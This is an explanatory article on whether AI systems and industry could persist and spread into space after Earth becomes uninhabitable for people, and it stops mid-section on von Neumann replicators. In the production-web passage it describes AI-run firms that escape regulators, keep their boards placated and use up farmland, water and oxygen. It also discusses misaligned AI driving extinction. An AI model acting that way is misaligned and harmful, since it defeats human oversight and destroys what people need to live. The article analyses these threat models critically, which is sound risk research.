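# Machine expansion into space after the Earth becomes uninhabitable for people

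## What would it mean for civilisation to continue without people?

Machine expansion after people is a hypothetical future in which the Earth can no longer support human beings, AI systems and the industry they run continue without them, and some of that industry spreads to other planets and stars. Philosophers, futures researchers and people who study the risks of AI have each written about parts of this. They have no data on it, so they work with definitions, physical limits, arguments and a few simple models. Claims based on physical limits deserve more trust than claims based on guesses about what machines would pursue.

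Suppose the Earth can no longer sustain a human population, whatever the cause. Nobody had settled anywhere else, and the last people have died. Chip factories, mines, data centres and spacecraft remain, and some of them are still running. Whether human civilisation has ended depends partly on engineering and partly on what one means by "human" and "civilisation". People who write about the far future mean surprisingly different things by these words.

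An AI agent is a system that picks its own intermediate steps towards a goal, acts, checks the result and continues without a person approving each step. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats this autonomy as a property of engineering and deployment, and does not assume anything about consciousness. A superintelligence is an AI with far more intellectual capacity than any human being. Alignment is the match between the goals an AI pursues and those its makers or users intended, and an AI without that match is misaligned. Machine successors are AI systems and the industry they run, descended from human technology and operating without people.

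### What counts as human civilisation

*Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) tries to map every long-run path open to civilisation. The paper has fourteen authors and grew out of a workshop discussion in Sweden in 2017. It sorts the paths into four classes. On a status quo trajectory, civilisation stays broadly as it is. On a catastrophe trajectory, one or more events seriously harm it. On a technological transformation trajectory, a radical breakthrough, in AI for instance, puts it on a fundamentally different course. On an astronomical trajectory, it expands beyond its home planet. The map is conceptual, and the paper presents its curves as illustrations without any claim to precision.

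Baum and colleagues allow their classes to overlap, and an Earth with running factories but no people would belong to several. It would be a catastrophe for people, a technological transformation because industry runs itself, and an astronomical trajectory if that industry leaves the planet. The only class it would not fit is the status quo, which Baum and colleagues doubt would last into the distant future.

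They define "human civilization" very broadly, as any civilisation that traces to the current human population, including those led by non-biological beings that people or their genetic descendants have engineered. They chose this definition so that they could study the far future without stopping at every step to ask whether the civilisation was still in some sense human. Over long enough periods, human descendants would probably become a different species in any case.

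Under a definition based only on ancestry, a city of robots on a moon of Jupiter with no people in it counts as human civilisation, and so does the industry of a misaligned AI that killed everyone.

That definition leaves open how much machinery makes a civilisation. Baum and colleagues cite dictionary definitions that stress advanced cultural, organisational, social and technological development, and a mine and a smelter that keep supplying each other for a century would hardly qualify. The definition also doesn't establish that the robot city would be worth having. Baum and colleagues deliberately leave the vertical axis of their graphs unlabelled, partly because familiar measures, even population, may not apply to a civilisation led by something other than *Homo sapiens*.

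The paper also leaves unresolved whether the replacement of people by machines would be a catastrophe or an improvement. In its discussion of catastrophe, human extinction reduces population, economic production and quality of life to zero. A footnote allows a possible exception, in which automated technology keeps production going without human upkeep, but describes the technology of 2019 as too little automated for that. "Runaway artificial intelligence" is on the paper's list of extinction risks. Yet a later passage suggests that technology might bring a massive improvement by replacing humanity outright with something superior, an idea it calls controversial. Both descriptions could fit the same physical events. Choosing between them requires knowing what the replacement is like, as well as where it came from.

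Other writers' definitions include more conditions, and *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) compares two of them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", so a superintelligence that wiped out our species would itself be humanity, and humanity would not be extinct. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill count non-biological descendants as human only if their moral status is at least comparable to ours. An AI that ran a large industry with great skill but had no experiences would meet Baum's definition and Bostrom's. It would probably not meet Greaves and MacAskill's, if moral status requires experience, and it would not meet the definition of a biologist who means *Homo sapiens*.

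In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns describes cases in which the species survives but humanity arguably doesn't. In one, a virus removes everyone's ability to reason. Their bodies go on living, but there is no more science, art or complex language. Anyone who thinks humanity has ended in this case must mean by "humanity" something like a set of capacities and achievements. Finneron-Burns points out that humanity in this sense could also continue after all humans are gone.

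The ambiguity does practical harm. Torres, one of Baum's co-authors, has since become a sharp critic of the wide usage. Torres (2025) observes in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* that two people can both say they oppose human extinction even if one wants to keep the species and the other would be content, or even pleased, to see a successor replace it.

### Extinction and existential catastrophe

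Extinction, in the strict sense, is the death of the last member of *Homo sapiens*. An existential catastrophe is an event that permanently destroys most of what humanity's future could have been, whether or not anyone survives. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* gives the philosopher Toby Ord's definition, "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", alongside Bostrom's. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity?* quotes Ord's further comment that his focus on humanity isn't meant to exclude successors to *Homo sapiens*.

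Many existential catastrophes, such as a permanent world dictatorship, would leave people alive, but humans might also go extinct without an existential catastrophe. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) starts by equating existential catastrophe with the extinction of the human species, then narrows this to *premature* extinction, because the species is bound to die out eventually, if only through the heat death of the universe. She also argues that the species as such should not matter. If artificial intelligence replaced people as the dominant kind of being, this need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided the replacements had the intelligence and sentience (capacity for experience) that made humans special.

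Her next attempt refers to intelligent and sentient life "on Earth", and she rejects it using a case much like the one here. If the Earth became uninhabitable, but people or relevantly similar successors had established equally good lives on other planets, the loss of life on Earth would not be an existential catastrophe, because location has no moral importance in itself. She arrives at the premature extinction of "Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life", then widens the idea to include cases without extinction, such as the dictatorship.

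Sienicki and Sienicki see the same difficulty but classify biological extinction as existential, on the assumption that it would also eliminate humanity's prospects. They note that anyone who thinks successors could carry those prospects forward would have to define continuity and revise the classification. Two estimates of "existential risk from AI" may therefore refer to different outcomes.

### Four outcomes after habitability loss

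With the last people gone, the possibilities divide like this:

1. Everything stops. Machines wear out and nothing replaces them. A probe that people launched earlier may coast for a very long time, but it makes nothing and repairs nothing.
2. Machines persist but stay put. They maintain and rebuild themselves on Earth and go no further.
3. Machines expand into space with goals that people would not endorse.
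4. Machines expand into space with values that people would endorse.

Human-originated values are goals or values that trace causally to people, whether or not people would like the result. Human-endorsed values are the narrower class that people would approve of on reflection. For example, a mining firm's production target might be copied from machine to machine until it was in force around another star. The target came from people, but that future would count as unendorsed expansion because nobody would want the target as the purpose of a galaxy.

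Machines that never leave the Earth would also stop eventually. Baum and colleagues point out that space offers far more room, whereas a civilisation confined to the Earth has limited matter, sunlight and time, and would presumably die out when the swelling Sun engulfs the planet.

In an article for Salon (2023), Torres distinguishes three kinds of extinction that can be applied to these four outcomes. In terminal extinction, the species disappears for ever. In final extinction, it also leaves no successors. In normative extinction, it has successors, but they lack some attribute or capacity they ought to have. Terminal extinction occurs in all four outcomes, unless machines later rebuild people from stored biology. Final extinction occurs only if everything stops. Normative extinction is the fear about unendorsed expansion, but it could also occur if the machines stay on Earth.

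### A chain of conditions

Endorsed expansion needs four things to be true together. The machine economy must be self-sufficient, meaning that it can maintain, repair and reproduce itself with no human labour. It must have a motive to expand, and nothing must stop it from acting on that motive. It must have inherited values that people would endorse. And those values must last. Write $H$ for the starting point (habitability loss, no people, machines still in place) and $S$, $E$, $V$ and $D$ for self-sufficiency, expansion, inheritance of endorsed values and their durability. Then

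$$P(\text{endorsed expansion}\mid H)=P(S\mid H)\times P(E\mid S,H)\times P(V\mid E,S,H)\times P(D\mid V,E,S,H)$$

The vertical bar means "given", so the third factor is the chance that the machines have endorsed values, given that they are self-sufficient and expand.

As an example with invented numbers, if the four factors are 0.5, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.5, their product is 0.03, so endorsed expansion has a 3% chance. The same factors give a 50% chance that everything stops, a 20% chance that machines stay put, and a 27% chance that they expand with goals people wouldn't endorse.

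The conditions matter because expansion and good values may not be independent, and the answer changes a lot if they aren't. To continue with the invented numbers, suppose that 40% of all self-sufficient machine economies have endorsed values and 60% expand. The third step should use the share with endorsed values among the economies that expand. That share depends on which economies expand, so it may not be 0.4.

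| Invented case | Chance of expanding with endorsed values | Chance of expanding without them | Share of expanders with endorsed values | Endorsed expansion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values make no difference to expansion | 60% | 60% | 40% | 6% |
| Endorsed values bring restraint | 30% | 80% | 20% | 3% |
| People built machines to carry their values into space | 90% | 40% | 60% | 9% |

In every row, 40% of self-sufficient economies have endorsed values and 60% expand, but the result still varies threefold. More careful arithmetic can't show which row is closest to the truth, because that depends on motives and design.

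Sienicki and Sienicki make the same point about their own model of AI risk. The multiplication rule for conditional probabilities doesn't assume independence, but the separate chances of avoiding several bad endpoints can't in general be multiplied together, and estimates with different starting conditions or time horizons can't simply be combined. The time horizon matters most here for durability, because a forecaster has to decide whether values must last a thousand years or a billion before estimating the probability that they will.

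The chain also leaves out the possibility that machines might begin with goals nobody would endorse and adopt better ones much later, perhaps after they had spread. That would be another route to a similar outcome, and its probability would need to be added. The probability seems hard to estimate, but leaving it out amounts to assuming that it is zero.

Whether any of these outcomes would be good is a separate question. International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reported in October that Musk had suggested humanity might succeed by starting up a superintelligence that spreads beyond Earth. That is a claim about value, and one could accept it while thinking the event very unlikely. Human approval doesn't settle whether an outcome is good either, since people can approve on reflection of something bad, and machines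 with goals no person would choose might still do good. Greaves mentions an AI without sentience that takes over, outlives humanity, and then creates large numbers of beings with high welfare. Baum and colleagues allow that expansion into space could be worse than nothing if the lives it multiplied were bad enough.

The value placed on endorsed expansion can determine whether the gamble has a positive expected value, even with the probabilities fixed at 3% for endorsed expansion and 27% for unendorsed expansion. If stopping and staying put are both worth zero, unendorsed expansion is worth minus one, and endorsed expansion is worth plus five, the expected value is 0.15 minus 0.27, or −0.12. If endorsed expansion is instead worth plus ten, the expected value is 0.30 minus 0.27, or 0.03.

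## How could the Earth become uninhabitable for people but not for machines?

The scenario begins when the Earth becomes uninhabitable for people, and it can continue only if machines survive the change. They might, because people and machines need different things.

### What each of them needs

A resting human body gives off roughly 100 watts of heat. In hot air it can shed that heat only by sweating, and sweat cools only when it evaporates, so humid heat kills at lower temperatures than dry heat. The usual estimate of the limit is a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C, the reading on a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth. Above that, even a healthy person lying in the shade with plenty to drink overheats within hours. People also need food, fresh water and oxygen. The highest permanent towns are at about the altitude where the air holds half as much oxygen as at sea level.

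A data centre or a smelter needs power, cooling, materials and repair. Many processors run happily at 80 °C, so air at 50 °C still cools them, though less well. Oxygen is mostly a nuisance to metal, and a planet without it would have less rust and no fires. (It would also have no combustion engines, so the power would have to come from sunlight, nuclear reactions or the heat of the ground.)

But machines also depend on their surroundings for cooling. Chamayou (2026) points out that the "heat sink" on a computer chip has a misleading name. The metal plate passes the heat on to the room, which warms the air needed for cooling. This was a serious problem for early computers, which had thousands of hot tubes. A planet covered in machinery would have the same problem on a larger scale, and it could lose the heat only by radiating it into space.

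Repair is the hardest need for machines to meet. Human bodies can heal and reproduce on a diet of plants, and no machine built so far can do anything similar. We assume for now that machines can meet this need.

### The brightening Sun

The Sun will end human life on Earth eventually if nothing else does and nobody intervenes. Fusion makes its core denser, a denser core burns hydrogen faster, and so it slowly brightens. Haqq-Misra and Wolf (2026), in *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere*, use this approximation:

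$$\frac{S}{S_0}=\left(1-0.38\,\frac{t}{t_0}\right)^{-1}$$

Here $S$ is the sunlight reaching the Earth $t$ years from now, $S_0$ is today's value and $t_0$ is 4.55 billion years. A billion years from now the Earth will receive about 9% more sunlight.

The carbon cycle counteracts changes in the Earth's temperature. Rain dissolves carbon dioxide and reacts with silicate rocks, rivers carry the products to the sea, and the carbon ends up in sediment until volcanoes return it to the air. If warmth speeds up the reaction with the rocks, a brighter Sun causes carbon dioxide levels to fall, which weakens the greenhouse effect and keeps the temperature steady. This harms plants, which need carbon dioxide for photosynthesis. About 95% of vegetation uses a form of photosynthesis called C3, which by the traditional estimate fails below about 150 parts per million (ppm). A rarer form, C4, which maize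 and sugar cane use, works down to about 10 ppm.

Haqq-Misra and Wolf ran a three-dimensional climate model for two extreme cases. In one, carbon dioxide falls just enough to keep the Earth's temperature constant as the Sun brightens, and in the other, carbon dioxide stays constant and the Earth warms.

| Time from now | Extra sunlight | Carbon dioxide that keeps the Earth near 15 °C | Mean temperature if carbon dioxide stays at 400 ppm |
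|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 0% | 400 ppm | 15 °C |
| 0.5 billion years | 4.4% | 135 ppm | 23 °C |
| 1.0 billion years | 9.1% | 34 ppm | 28 °C |
| 1.5 billion years | 14.3% | 6 ppm | 36 °C |
| 2.0 billion years | 20% | 0.45 ppm | 75 °C |

If the thermostat worked perfectly, the weather would stay pleasant and the oceans full, but wheat and rice would be failing within 500 million years because they are C3 plants, and maize would fail later. Machines could still operate in these conditions after people could no longer farm.

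Estimates of how long plants will survive have grown more than tenfold. In 1982, James Lovelock and Michael Whitfield used a very simple climate model, treated the end of C3 plants as the end of the biosphere, and estimated 100 million years. Ken Caldeira and James Kasting (1992) included C4 plants and estimated 900 million years, with overheating as a separate limit at 1.5 billion. Most later estimates fell between 500 million and about a billion years. *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (Graham and colleagues, 2024) cites newer data suggesting that the reaction with rocks that removes carbon dioxide from the air speeds up only weakly as the climate warms. Plants would then die from heat rather than from a lack of carbon dioxide, in 1.6 to 1.86 billion years. *Seafloor Weathering and Stochastic Outgassing Unlikely to Significantly Shorten the Future Lifespan*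 (2025) adds reactions on the ocean floor, which most earlier models left out. These could lower the upper limit, but the biosphere is still likely to last at least a billion years.

Haqq-Misra and Wolf estimate that plants will survive for another 1.35 to 1.87 billion years, depending on how the carbon cycle regulates temperature and how much heat or how little carbon dioxide plants can tolerate. Earlier studies agreed on about a billion years, but Haqq-Misra and Wolf point out that most of them took their climate calculations from one family of simplified models, which seems to exaggerate the warming from a brighter Sun.

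These dates are for plants, and people would probably die out sooner. In the fixed-carbon case, the Earth's mean temperature reaches 36 °C in 1.5 billion years, while plants are still growing. Since that is an average over day and night and all latitudes, much of the planet would be past the wet-bulb limit. Oxygen may run out even earlier. In *The future life span of Earth's oxygenated atmosphere*, Ozaki and Reinhard (2021) ran a combined model of climate and chemistry many times with varying assumptions. On average, oxygen stayed above 1% of its present level for another 1.08 ± 0.14 billion years, then dropped sharply. Plants make oxygen, and gases and minerals from the Earth's interior use it up, so a failing biosphere can't replace it fast enough. People would suffocate long before the level fell to 1%. However, Ozaki and Reinhard relied on the simplified climate models that may overestimate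 warming, so their date could be too early.

The Earth becomes uninhabitable for machines too when it loses its oceans. In a moist greenhouse, warm air carries water vapour high into the atmosphere, where sunlight splits it and the hydrogen escapes to space. Eric Wolf and Owen Toon (2015) estimate that conditions for water-based life will end in about 2.1 billion years. In another three-dimensional model, by Leconte and colleagues (2013), the oceans begin to boil away after only 1.1 billion years through a runaway greenhouse, in which evaporation and warming reinforce each other. If Leconte's model is right, the longer estimates of plant survival are wrong, and machines would have little time on Earth after people.

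All of this assumes that nobody intervenes. Haqq-Misra and Wolf mention sunshades, moving the Earth to a wider orbit, and removing mass from the Sun to slow its ageing. A civilisation that could spread between the stars could presumably build a sunshade. So if the Sun kills the last people on Earth, either nobody was able to prevent it or those who could chose not to.

### Catastrophes that spare the equipment

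An extreme pandemic is the simplest fast case, because a virus would kill people without damaging electrical equipment. The grid would fail without operators, but its components would remain intact. The Earth would be uninhabitable in the full sense if the pathogen persisted in animals or soil and killed any newcomer, but if it died out with its last host, the planet would be empty of people and still habitable.

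Most other catastrophes would damage both people and machines. A large asteroid impact or a volcanic super-eruption would wreck whatever was nearby and darken the sky elsewhere. The darkness would end harvests and reduce the output of solar panels, but nuclear reactors would keep working. A nuclear war might well be harder on advanced industry than on humanity, because attackers aim missiles at cities and power stations, and chip factories are concentrated in far fewer places than people are. A severe solar storm could burn out power grids without hurting anyone directly.

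People are spread out and can get by with simple tools, while advanced industry is concentrated and its parts depend on one another, so a catastrophe would usually stop industry before it killed everyone. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that anyone arguing for extinction must explain why intervention, adaptation and survival would all fail, for populations in very different circumstances. Anyone arguing for extinction that leaves working machinery must also explain why the machinery would fare better than the people. No past pandemic has come close to this outcome, and the case that a future one could rests on what seems physically possible.

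They also distinguish losing the ability to have children from extinction, which suggests a slower way for people to die out. If everyone became infertile, the last generation would have perhaps eighty years to prepare its machines to operate without people. A plague that killed everyone within a few months would leave only the machines already running.

### The production web

Industry itself could make the Earth uninhabitable. In 2021 the AI researcher Andrew Critch described how this might happen with no villain and no single powerful AI, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. He calls the result the "production web", and it grows roughly like this:

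1. Software companies sell a management assistant that reads a firm's accounts and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do nearly all of their work.
2. Firms that automate get faster, and firms that don't fall behind.
3. Mostly automated companies in materials, construction, property and utilities trade with one another. With robotic manufacturers among them, they can build almost anything and need no input from outside the web.
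4. One company extends the assistant to software engineering, so that the system can upgrade itself. Nearly all of the human staff leave, with generous retirement packages.
5. Goods become very cheap. The companies trade in digital currencies, and regulators lose the paper trail. Competition law asks whether consumers are worse off, and they aren't.
6. Company boards can no longer tell whether the firms serve people or merely keep them happy. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, the facilities are well defended and supply people's basic needs.
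7. The companies no longer need to appease anyone. They gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch retells the story with engineers automated before managers, and again with banks that automate to keep up, and the ending is the same each time. He uses these versions to illustrate "robust agent-agnostic processes", which tend to reach the same result whoever carries out the steps. Competition drives the process here, so fixing or shutting down one company would not stop it. Critch would instead look for ways to relieve the competitive pressure.

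Critch's story is weakest near its end. If each firm still served its owners, they would surely spend some of its enormous output on food and air, and keeping everyone alive would cost very little by comparison. So the firms must have stopped serving their owners. In the story, this is partly because of ordinary misalignment, since the companies' real objectives are opaque parameters left over from training on good business practice. A defender could say that this could happen without badly built machines, as long as boards kept giving up oversight for speed because their rivals did. That seems a believable account of how oversight is lost, but it explains less well why nobody, human or machine, pays for the farmland later, when the shortage is obvious.

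The list of lost resources also groups together things that would disappear at very different speeds. The atmosphere holds about 1.2 million billion tonnes of oxygen, and burning fossil fuels uses up about 37 billion tonnes a year. At that rate the oxygen would last about 30,000 years, and the fuel would run out long before then. Factories could cover the farmland in far less than 30,000 years.

### Substrate-needs convergence

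The philosopher Forrest Landry and the writer Remmelt Ellen make a much stronger claim about artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do the full range of intellectual work. *Substrate Needs Convergence* presents the theory that once AGI forms a self-sufficient machine ecosystem, evolutionary pressure would gradually push it towards expanding itself and, in the long run, towards conditions in which biological life can't survive. They argue that no design could avoid this, even in principle. *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*, a summary of Landry's work for general readers, extends the conclusion to all carbon-based life on the planet.

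Ellen's *The convergent dynamic we missed* argues that no built-in system for detecting and correcting errors can track most of the effects that huge numbers of interacting machine components have on their surroundings. Some of those effects happen to help the components that produced them last longer or multiply, so components of that kind become more common, whatever anyone intended. Ellen argues that because these components are made of different materials from us, the surroundings that help them are ones we can't live in.

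A reader replying to the LessWrong version of Ellen's essay objected that an AI in charge of the world could foresee this and move itself onto biological hardware. A simpler objection is that machines can have the lethal conditions they need without spreading them across the Earth. Making chips takes furnaces near 1,000 °C and several poisonous gases, and manufacturers keep all of it inside a building. Selection also needs errors that escape correction. Engineers can check a digital copy bit by bit, but they can't check every physical side effect of a global industry, so the argument still has some force for those side effects.

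This reasoning supports the conclusion that machines that maintain themselves without people have no automatic reason to keep the Earth within conditions people can tolerate. The claim "impossible in principle" goes well beyond that.

### Waste heat

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence's power plants and computers could make the Earth lethally hot as an unintended side effect. This heating can be calculated, because nearly all the power a machine uses ends up as heat, and the planet can lose heat only by radiating it.

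Humanity uses about 20 terawatts of non-solar power, or 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) gives the same figure. This is far less than the 240 watts per square metre that the Earth radiates to space, but after ten doublings, power use would be about 20,000 terawatts, or 40 watts per square metre.

A body radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, so a 1% rise in temperature gets rid of about 4% more heat. For small changes,

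$$\Delta T\approx\frac{T}{4}\times\frac{\Delta F}{F}$$

where $F$ is the heat radiated and $T$ is the Earth's temperature as seen from space, 255 K. (The ground is warmer than that because greenhouse gases trap heat.) With $\Delta F=40$ and $F=240$, the warming comes to a little over 10 K. The full fourth-power law gives these figures, still with no feedbacks:

| Doublings of non-solar power | Power | Heat per square metre | Warming before feedbacks |
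|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 terawatts | 0.04 W | 0.01 K |
| 5 | 640 terawatts | 1.3 W | 0.3 K |
| 10 | 20,000 terawatts | 40 W | 10 K |
| 11 | 41,000 terawatts | 80 W | 19 K |
| 12 | 82,000 terawatts | 160 W | 35 K |

After five of the ten doublings, the warming would be barely noticeable, because exponential growth produces nearly all of it in the last few doublings before the limit.

Feedbacks would add to this warming, and the solar models give a rough idea of how much. The Earth would absorb about 40 extra watts per square metre if the Sun were 17% brighter, which by the formula above will happen 1.7 billion years from now. In Haqq-Misra and Wolf's fixed-carbon case, the mean temperature at about that date is 50 °C, a rise of about 35 K. The comparison isn't exact, because sunlight and factory heat don't arrive in the same places, but it suggests that the warming would be far more than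 10 K, which would itself put people in serious trouble.

Balbi and Lingam find that if power use grew by only 1% a year, an Earth-like planet would become uninhabitable within about 1,000 years. That fits the table, since ten doublings take roughly 700 years at that rate. If an automated economy doubled its power use every year, ten doublings would take ten years.

The calculation covers power from fusion, fission and fossil fuels, as well as sunlight collected in space and beamed down. Solar panels on the ground add heat only by absorbing sunlight that the ground would have reflected, since the rest would have turned into heat anyway. Dark panels on pale desert therefore warm the planet a little. But a machine economy powered by ground-level sunlight could grow very large without making the Earth too hot for people, although it might still take the farmland.

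*The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) treats waste heat as strictly proportional to the scale and speed of computing, which holds if efficiency is fixed. But better chips do more work per joule, so computing can grow faster than heat, at least for a while. Mines and smelters have much less room to improve their efficiency.

### Would machines need a cool Earth too?

James Lovelock, whose Gaia theory holds that living things help to keep the Earth fit for life, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. In his book *Novacene* (2019), he expected electronic beings, which he called cyborgs, to become the planet's leading intelligence, but this didn't worry him. *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (Lovelock, 2020), an extract from the book, says that cyborgs will need people and the whole organic world to keep the climate cool, so there will be no war between them. He thought overheating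 was the greatest threat to life on Earth. The NZ Herald repeats his example of how life helps with cooling: on a hot day, a conifer stays cooler than a slate roof because it evaporates water.

Lovelock is right that machines have a stake in the climate. Cooling a processor becomes expensive when it is 75 °C outside, and a planet without oceans would be worse. But machines can tolerate much more warming than people can. Somewhere around 10 or 20 K of warming, people would be dying in large numbers, while data centres would have somewhat higher cooling bills. The machines' interest in keeping the Earth cool enough for themselves would therefore not protect people.

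Lovelock also treats the cyborgs' need for a cool planet as a need for people. Trees and plankton do the cooling he describes, and they would do it without us. Even they may be replaceable. The Economist's *Cyborgs will save humanity, says James Lovelock* notes that the cyborgs would probably use other kinds of geoengineering as well, and with a good enough sunshade they would not need the forests. The rock thermostat would also keep working in some form on a lifeless Earth, since carbonate settles out of seawater even without organisms to build shells. Lovelock says only that the cyborgs will need us "initially at least".

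Industry could also move into orbit, where factories and computers radiate their heat straight into space. Machines that did most of their work there could let the Earth warm or cool, so they would no longer have the incentive that Lovelock relied on. But the move could also remove the problem, because that industry would no longer heat the ground. Timing matters a lot, because machines would have to build the first space industry from the Earth. If that took them past the eighth or ninth doubling, people would be relying on the move happening promptly.

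### How much time each route leaves

The solar route is the best supported, because it rests on stellar physics and on climate models that disagree mainly about the date. It also needs the least attention now, because there are hundreds of millions of years to prepare. Even 500 million years is about 100,000 times as long as writing has existed. Whoever faces the problem will probably not be *Homo sapiens*, and decisions that people make this century will have very little effect on their machines.

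A pandemic could come in any year, and waste heat could become lethal within decades or centuries, depending on how fast an automated economy grows. The evidence that either will end human life is much weaker, but if either did, people living now or their near descendants would have built the machines that remained.

The cause would also affect which machines were left. A plague would leave the machines people had been using, probably with goals their owners had chosen, and quite possibly unable to keep themselves going. If the cause were a production web or a lethal build-up of heat, the remaining machines would be the ones that had let everyone die, and they would be fully able to keep themselves going.

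## Could machines keep themselves running and growing without people?

If everyone died tonight, most machines would stop within days, because nearly all of them need electricity and people keep the power stations running. A machine economy without people would have to run the power stations itself and do the mining, manufacturing and repair they depend on.

### What would fail, and in what order

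One of the few step-by-step estimates of how long electricity would last without people comes from *When the zombies take over how long till the electricity fails*, on the question-and-answer website The Straight Dope. A reader had asked how long North America's power would last if zombies overran it within hours. Una, who wrote the answer, had spent months in power station control rooms, and asked nuclear operators and pipeline experts for their guesses.

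| Type of power station | What would probably stop it | Time it could run unattended |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | Empty fuel bunkers, or an unanswered alarm (a critical one sounds every 1 to 3 hours) | 12 to 18 hours |
| Natural gas | Falling pressure in the pipeline | 1 to 3 days |
| Nuclear | A step that requires an operator | A few days to a week |
| Hydroelectric | A broken component | Days or weeks |

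The grid would fail sooner than many of its power stations, because each failure puts more strain on the rest. Una expected scattered blackouts after 4 to 6 hours and a loss of power across most of the United States and Canada within 24. In the blackout of August 2003, more than 265 power plants shut down within a few hours even though operators were trying to prevent it. The operators also isolated a working section of the grid in western New York and later used it to restart the rest. Without them, that section would have failed too.

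These are informal guesses, and the article dates from when coal supplied half of US electricity. Coal now supplies less than a fifth. Solar and wind farms don't need fuel, but most shut down automatically when the grid fails.

Data centres have batteries and diesel generators, usually with enough fuel for a few days at most. An AI capable of repairing the grid would have to do it before its own power ran out, using whatever robots were already in the right places.

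Even if an AI kept its power on, parts would still wear out. A brief review in *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) finds that most power plants need regular replacement of key equipment, and that there is little precedent for running one without modern supply chains. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, puts the lifetime of a GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI systems, at about five to seven years. If half of a stock of ten million chips failed every six years, about 10,000 would still work after sixty years. A lack of new chips would therefore take decades to shut down an AI that had stockpiled them, while a power failure would take days.

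During COVID-19, grid operators had to prepare to run power systems with fewer workers. IEEE Spectrum's *Powering Through the Pandemic* describes their fear that mass illness would leave power plants and lines damaged or unusable. Utilities isolated key workers, postponed non-critical maintenance and, in some places, housed crews on site, according to *Data-driven Operation of the Resilient Electric Grid* (2020). Operators of one Utah plant expected to manage with a skeleton crew for an extended period. A small crew can evidently run a power station for a while, but it depends on many people elsewhere for fuel and spare parts.

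*Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics* (Mulhall, Ozbek and colleagues, 2025) uses an upper estimate of 45 million vital workers in the United States. About 28 million of them work in farming and healthcare, which machines could do without. That leaves roughly 17 million in industry, services and the military. These figures cover only the United States, which imports many of its chips.

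### How far automation has got

In 2019, Baum and colleagues wrote that technology was not automated enough to keep production going without human upkeep. That is still true in late 2026. According to Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter by the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, removing people from any major sector of the economy would still stop all of its output. Tractors and combine harvesters have made farmers far more productive, but the machines would sit idle without them.

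Cotra defines three thresholds for each sector. At "adequacy", machines can produce something without people, however badly. At "parity", losing the machines would hurt output more than losing the people. At "supremacy", output would rise if the people left, as it would in chess, where a computer now plays better without a human partner. She thinks AI research is close to adequacy, or might conceivably have reached it already. AI production, which includes power stations, chip factories and the companies that equip them, is further away.

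To be self-sufficient, machines would have to be at least adequate in every sector they depend on. Cotra defines a self-sufficient AI population as one that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if everyone died. It could start by rewriting its software so that more copies fit on the same chips, but eventually it would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build power stations to run them. It would also have to cope with pollution from its own industry, solar storms and its first mines running out. Ability alone would not be enough. Even if AI systems could run power stations with robots, there might be no robots there when the people died if people had kept those jobs for themselves.

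In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered robotics for years, disagree about when AI could sustain itself without people. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within twenty years, gives a median of fifty years, and thinks there is a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

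Much of their disagreement is about robots. Manufacturers already make humanoid robots by the thousand, but the robots aren't very useful yet. Cotra suspects their software is the main problem, and software is improving quickly. Lee points to their hands, which lack the touch sensors and fine control of human hands. Lee also points to repairs, because a robot can't do much work if a motor in its elbow wears out every week.

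Repairs matter even more in an economy without people. Suppose that building a robot takes 50 robot-weeks of labour, counting everything from the mine to final assembly. A robot that breaks down for good after 20 weeks can't replace itself, so the population shrinks. One that lasts 250 weeks can do five times the work needed to replace itself, and the surplus can go into maintaining everything else. (These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones.)

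Lee worries about mining because a machine may do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, but somebody has to be there to do the other 1%. He expects many industries to work this way, with specialised machines doing 95 to 99% of a job and a person carrying parts or fixing breakdowns. For a company's profits, 99% automation is nearly as good as 100%, but without people the last 1% can stop the whole process.

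Chip-making also depends on skills that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left their machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers know things like which settings keep a particular machine from failing. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on these jobs because chips are so profitable, and that a sufficiently capable AI could learn the rest by trial and error, as a new workforce would.

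Cotra's reply seems strongest for chip factories, where money is plentiful and the work happens in a few buildings, and weaker for the thousands of dull jobs further up the supply chain. She expects general-purpose robots to take on those jobs together, much as one language model learned many kinds of writing at once. Lee's best evidence is that sidewalk delivery robots still weren't everywhere six years after he visited a company whose robots worked well, though he couldn't say exactly why. Neither forecast uses a count of the people the machines now need. Cotra guesses tens of millions, and would like someone to map the whole supply chain and track the number over time.

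### Machines that build machines

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could, in principle, build a copy of itself. His design has four parts:

1. A constructor, which can build any machine if it has a description of that machine.
2. A copier, which duplicates descriptions.
3. A controller, which runs the other two in the right order.
4. A description of the constructor, copier and controller.

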